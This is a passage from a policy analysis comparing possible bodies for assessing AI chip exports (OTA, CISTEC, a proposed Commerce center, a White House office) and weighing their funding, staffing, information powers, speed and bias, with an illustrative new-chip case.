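| Economic Security Center (proposed) | Specialists hired under flexible rules | Government offices that need advice | Compulsory surveys |
| Office of Global Competition Analysis (proposed) | An outside research centre and borrowed officials | Three White House advisers | None |
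| Pilot network | University researchers, mostly | The researchers | None |
| CISTEC | 60 staff and about 1,600 company volunteers | Its committees | None |
| Dual-Use Coordination Group | National and EU officials | The Commission and national governments | Left to national authorities |

### Where it sits and who pays

An office inside Congress can criticise a department without its permission. Congress created OTA partly because members no longer wanted to accept the executive branch's scientific claims without checking them. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, chose the director for up to six years and could dismiss him. A modern OTA could examine BIS's chip limits even if BIS objected, whereas BIS controls the agendas of its own committees. But it might not learn of a new limit until BIS had published it.

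The Economic Security Center would be much closer to the decisions, and its engineers could help BIS while it was still drafting a rule. But Commerce also promotes American exports, and the Center would do some of that work. Besides giving technical advice, it would look for regulations that hold industry back and help the government support American investment abroad. An engineer there who thought a chip too dangerous to sell might have to object to a sale the Commerce secretary was about to announce.

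Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when BIS wrote its first two AI chip rules, was one of the task force's three chairs. Another chair runs the arms maker Lockheed Martin, and the members included an executive from Dell, which sells servers containing Nvidia's chips. They took part as individuals, alongside several academics, and did not have to agree with every recommendation. The task force favoured fewer controls with higher penalties. This would please exporters, but it would also help BIS, which has too few staff.

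The Office of Global Competition Analysis would answer to the White House. The President would set it up, and his advisers on science, economics and national security would jointly choose its priorities. *The American Technology Leadership Act*, a summary of an earlier version of the bill by Senators Bennet, Sasse and Warner, argued that the Pentagon compares American tanks and aircraft with those of other countries but nobody does the same for AI. An office in the White House would have been near the people who wrote the November 2026 rule on remote access. It would also have been easy to sideline over the H200, because a president who has already decided to allow a sale can keep the question off the office's list of priorities.

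Industry funding protects an office from annual budget fights. Japan's CISTEC was founded in 1989, two years after the country discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union without licences. The trade ministry, METI, supported it financially until 2011. Its budget is now about $8 million a year (Ono, 2024, *CISTEC's Roles and Activities*). Members' fees provide 40 per cent, and most of the rest comes from its database, publications and seminars.

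CISTEC's fees average about $4,200 across its 700 associated members and 64 universities, so an ordinary member could leave without doing much damage. But Nvidia sells most American AI chips, so if chip designers paid for an assessment office in proportion to their sales, Nvidia would provide most of the budget. A flat fee would reduce Nvidia's influence, and so would a levy on every licensed shipment if the money went to the Treasury first.

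### Full-time staff and access to secrets

Full-time engineers can start work on a question the day it arrives, and they remember what a company told them about its last chip. The Office of Technology Assessment had a budget of $21.3 million in 1995, its last full year, and hired contractors when its staff lacked the expertise. But engineers who leave industry gradually lose touch with it. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment therefore proposed fixed terms for its programme managers, as at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each manager would know one field well and pay outside researchers to work on particular problems.

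The pilot's leaders also considered a closed group whose members elect new ones, like the science advisory group JASON. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *A Vision for the Future* says they rejected this model because members might think alike and protect their own funding. The leaders also wanted to be able to call on whoever best suited a particular problem.

The trial cost $4 million and covered five subjects, including semiconductors. Researchers completed the first demonstrations in six months and combined the results in nine, which is fast for academic research. The semiconductor team wanted worker training aimed at regions with new chip factories, and more money for devices that might replace today's transistors. It also found that American researchers had less access to commercial production technology than researchers in competitor countries, and recommended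 requiring subsidized factories to provide more access.

None of this concerned exports, but a permanent assessment body could learn from how the team worked. Its leader had worked for a chip start-up and a consultancy to the industry. Halfway through the project, the researchers met companies, officials and other academics to discuss their work. They had expected industry to oppose one recommendation, but the companies at the meeting supported it. An assessor who doesn't consult companies can therefore misjudge their interests as well as their products.

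The team reported that its main difficulty was a shortage of analysts who combine advanced methods with deep knowledge of the industry and have no stake in the result. Commerce then hired the team's leader to put his findings into practice. The hire helped Commerce, but it shows how easily a small office could lose its best engineer. A new office would compete with BIS, the Energy Department's laboratories and Nvidia for the same small group of people.

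Staff with security clearances could compare a chip's measured performance with what the intelligence agencies know about a Chinese weapons laboratory. But the office would wait months for background checks, lose candidates who cannot get a clearance, and have fewer outsiders who could review its work. It could reduce these problems by keeping most of the engineering unclassified and clearing only the staff who assess military uses.

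The EU relies on specialists in 27 governments, which spares it the cost of a large central staff. Its coordination group met eight times in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). National authorities supplied technical expertise for the common list of controlled goods, and EU Monitor describes a separate expert group on emerging technologies. This arrangement depends on the governments' willingness to cooperate, because a security clearance does not oblige anyone to share files.

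In December 2025 the European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* called for better collection and analysis of information. The plans include an information hub in the EU's diplomatic service and a committee of trusted advisers from companies, according to CSIS's *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*. But the German Marshall Fund's *Too Little to Meet the Moment* predicts resistance, because many governments do not want to give Brussels sensitive information. They doubt that it can keep secrets or that it understands companies' concerns. American departments also have trouble sharing information, though on a smaller scale. BIS, for example, kept its reports on foreign buyers where few Defense and Energy staff could read them.

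### Getting facts from companies

OTA's board could subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote. It had six voting members from each party, so a subpoena needed votes from both. This protected companies from partisan investigations, but a chip maker could have avoided a subpoena by keeping one party's members united against it. Executive departments had to give OTA the information it requested. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so it could have demanded Nvidia's designs but would have needed someone else to test the chips.

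The Office of Global Competition Analysis would get other agencies' data on written request, with safeguards for secret sources. It could only ask companies for information or buy what was commercially available. It could therefore read the licence applications BIS already has, but it would see the specifications of a chip planned for 2028 only if the designer volunteered them.

The Council on Foreign Relations task force proposed using the compulsory surveys that the Defense Production Act allows. It also wanted a fast "teardown" programme, run with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, in which engineers would take products apart. A teardown could reveal disabled circuits in a chip, or show how close a Chinese rival had come to matching it. But the engineers would need the finished product, which might already be on sale by then.

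Compelling companies to answer gets information they would rather withhold, but lawyers will check each answer, and engineers will say less than they might in a friendly conversation. The task force also proposed new legal protections, modelled on a 2015 law on cyber threats, for companies that share information. An office could ask first and use its legal powers only for what a company refuses to supply.

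CISTEC relies on about 1,600 volunteers from member companies, who sit on its committees and working groups, including one committee for electronics and another for information technology. In its brochure, CISTEC (2018) says the subjects it analyses for the government include foreign availability and whether a product can realistically be controlled. The volunteers probably know a good deal about foreign competitors, but many of them would also profit if the government decided that a control was pointless.

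Ono, a former senior researcher at CISTEC, says the ministry finds it hard to tell whether a request would help one industry or all of them. CISTEC merges its members' requests into proposals that industry as a whole supports. This guards against a single company's special pleading, but not against a bias all the companies share. She also says Japanese companies find it hard to approach the ministry directly, which gives them a reason to go through CISTEC. Nvidia's top lawyer could call the head of BIS, so the company would have less use for an intermediary.

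Assessors can also work inside the company. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

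The METR staff examine AI models, not chips, but a chip maker could admit resident engineers in the same way. The engineers could see a design long before it went on sale and notice when colleagues began adjusting it to fit a legal limit. They might also find out which questions BIS had failed to ask. But people who work with a design team every day may come to share its view of the regulator, so the office would have to rotate them. Residents at Nvidia would also learn little about what happens to chips after a distributor in Malaysia resells them.

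Unlike a bank, which must admit its examiners, Anthropic admitted its evaluators voluntarily. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers) predicts that voluntary sharing by AI developers will become less reliable as they have more to lose from openness. It recommends that the government prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case voluntary sharing fails. Chip makers already have a lot to lose from openness.

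### Questions, deadlines and replies

OTA accepted requests from congressional committee chairs and its own board, and its director could propose studies after consulting the board. These limits kept its workload manageable. But a committee's senior minority member had to ask through the chair, and critics said OTA served only a narrow group in Congress. It would be safer for a chip assessment body to accept questions from each department that reviews licences and from both parties' leaders on the relevant committees. It would also need time for its own inquiries, because nobody in power may want to ask whether a popular export is dangerous.

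OTA's full reports could take 18 months or more, partly because outside experts reviewed them thoroughly. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, complained that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA also offered briefings and shorter papers. An 18-month study could still be useful for the next generation of chips, but it would be far too slow for a chip that goes on sale next quarter. An office could give a short answer within weeks, say how confident it was, and follow up with a longer study if needed.

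OTA normally published its work unless secrecy laws prevented it, and it set out options without recommending one. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and makes it harder for officials to suppress an unwelcome finding. But publishing the finding that an export limit ignores memory speed would also show chip designers how to get around the limit. The office could give BIS the finding first and publish it after a fixed period, whether or not BIS had corrected the rule.

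Publication can also come too late to be useful. The European Commission sent its report on export controls in 2024 to the Council, which represents national governments, in June 2026, about 18 months after the year ended. The 2023 Senate bill would give other agencies unclassified versions of the Office of Global Competition Analysis's work where practicable, but it would guarantee Congress only an annual report on the office's activities.

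Neither OTA's law nor the 2023 bill requires officials to respond to a finding. Such a duty would take up their time, and they might answer with stock phrases. American agencies already have to tell Congress in writing what they will do about GAO's recommendations, but Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on export licensing and then told GAO to expect no further response. Officials would find a narrower question harder to evade. BIS could have 30 days to state whether it agreed that a chip was faster than a restricted one at a particular task and, if so, why it was still allowing the sale.

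### One new chip and three ways to assess it

Suppose a company plans to start selling a new chip in China in six months. Its total processing performance is 2,390 and its performance density is 2.9, just below BIS's nearest limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It reads its memory at 3,900 gigabytes a second, which would let a single user run a large language model about 16 per cent faster than on an H100. BIS has to decide whether to restrict the chip, and the decision depends on how it performs in large groups, whether it would help Chinese weapons designers, and what Huawei could supply instead. The times that follow are illustrative, based loosely on how past assessment bodies have worked.

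An unpaid industry committee might take three to six months to advise BIS on a chip. It meets about four times a year, so BIS could wait almost three months for the first discussion, and members might want a second before giving advice. A member who works as an engineer for a rival company could spot the chip's fast memory within minutes, but might prefer not to mention it if his own company were planning a similar chip. Another member could work for the seller. Nobody would test the chip. Members with clearances could hear a secret briefing on military uses if BIS arranged one.

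A Pentagon task force might take 12 to 18 months, including the time Commerce would need to find a sponsor. Two earlier Defense Science Board studies took ten months and more than two and a half years. The task force's members would hear detailed intelligence briefings and could ask a government laboratory for tests. Conflict-of-interest law would exclude most of the seller's employees and shareholders, so the members would be less exposed to the seller's interests.

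But the task force would report after sales had begun. If the new chip earned $2.4 billion a quarter, as the H200 did in China in the three months to October 2026, a report that arrived after 15 months would come after about $7.2 billion in sales. BIS could avoid this by sending the company a letter requiring a licence while the task force worked. The company would then bear the cost of the delay, even if the chip turned out to be harmless.

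A permanent office with 30 security-cleared engineers, access to a laboratory and the power to demand documents might need ten weeks to assess a company's new chip. It could spend two weeks obtaining the design files and samples, four testing them, two comparing the results with intelligence, and two writing its report. If the company had made only a few samples, the engineers would have to simulate a large cluster, and their answer would be less certain. If the office had already asked for the company's plans, it could have raised a problem more than a year before launch.

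Thirty engineers would cost $7.2 million a year, at the $240,000 per person that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for BIS's chip-tracking staff. Laboratory time would be extra, but the office would still cost little compared with the value of the trade it would assess.

| Illustrative estimate | Unpaid committee | Temporary task force | Staffed permanent office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a finding | 3 to 6 months | 12 to 18 months | About 10 weeks |
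| Facts about the chip | What the seller offers and members already know | Briefings and perhaps commissioned tests | Design files and its own tests |
| Facts about military use | Occasional secret briefings | Detailed secret briefings | Regular access to intelligence |
| Main source of bias | The seller and its rivals | The sponsor's wording and members' industry ties | The host department and hopes of industry jobs |

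The committee could finish before the deadline and still give poor advice. The permanent office would do better only if it had its full set of powers. For example, without a right to demand samples, it would have to wait until the chip was on sale to examine it. Without cleared staff, it could say that the chip was fast but not whether that mattered to a weapons laboratory.

### The case against a new office

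Congress heard most of the objections to a permanent assessment body when it abolished the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed on 29 September 1995, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*. Republicans had just won both chambers and wanted a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, conceded that OTA did good work but said other agencies could do the same work. Supporters offered to cut OTA's budget by about a third and move it into the Congressional Research Service, but the transfer never took effect.

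Closing OTA saved money, but its work mostly stopped. OTA had produced about 750 reports and papers in some 23 years, while GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA's total includes short papers and workshop proceedings, so the comparison overstates the gap, but it still gives little support to the claim that other agencies were already doing the same job. GAO set up a larger science and technology office in 2019 and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The law that created OTA was still in force in 2020, so Congress could then have revived the office simply by funding it. The House voted $6 million for that purpose in 2019, but the final law left the money out.

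Duplication is a more serious objection for chips because so few people could assess them. If a new office hired 30 good engineers, some would probably come from BIS or the national laboratories. Congress could instead use the money to rebuild BIS, whose staff already have the licence files. Egan and colleagues would similarly give more money and authority to an existing body for AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rebuilding BIS would be quicker than creating an office, but its engineers would then be judging export limits set by the people they report to.

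Sponsors of the 2023 bill thought the worry about duplication was misplaced because nobody was bringing the existing information together. Senator Young told Government Executive (2024) that members of Congress had no obvious place in the government to turn to. This is a good argument for an office that can collect other agencies' findings on chips, but a weaker one for an office that would also repeat their tests.

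A new office could also delay export licences. Chip exporters already complain of long waits, and an extra ten weeks on every application would be hard to justify. The office could avoid most of the delay by assessing each new type of chip once, before companies applied to sell it, and by letting BIS proceed if a finding was late.

Chip makers could capture the body because its engineers would depend on them for samples, explanations and perhaps their next jobs. CISTEC has even closer ties to industry because it employs people on secondment from companies, although this gives it staff who know how exporters work. Fixed terms would keep the engineers' knowledge up to date but would also make them think about where to work next. A ban on joining an assessed company for a year or two after leaving would reduce that problem, but it would also discourage some good candidates.

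Political bias harmed OTA more than industry influence did. In the 1980s OTA published critical work on President Reagan's planned missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the project first, and said one study had disclosed highly sensitive information. Government missile-defence and weapons-laboratory experts questioned the study's accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by OTA's director praised it. Heritage thought those reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. Yet the same Heritage paper described OTA's quality controls as about as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office.

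An assessment of the H200 would have met the same reception. If the office had found the sales dangerous, the White House might have called it partisan, and if it had found them safe, opponents would have looked for Nvidia's influence. An evenly divided board would not have prevented this, because OTA had one and still met that reception. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment concluded that OTA lacked broad enough support in Congress, and noted that the Congressional Budget Office and GAO work on federal spending, which members always care about. An office that answered small, practical questions for licensing officials every week might be harder to abolish than one known mainly for long reports on controversial subjects.

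Some critics of American chip policy would say that the government knows enough but lacks the will to act on it. The long delays in acting on the H20's memory and on chip rentals abroad support this view, as does the H200 decision. The basic facts were already available each time, so a better laboratory would have added little.

A lack of knowledge was also a problem in other cases, such as the A800's slower links and the dispute over tracking chips. If an office had settled that dispute in 2025, Congress might have voted on the Chip Security Act a year earlier.

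An office could also have some effect when officials lacked the will to act, as long as it published its findings and they had to reply. If the office had reported on the H20's memory in November 2023, the government could still have allowed the sales, but it would have had to tell Congress that it was doing so deliberately.
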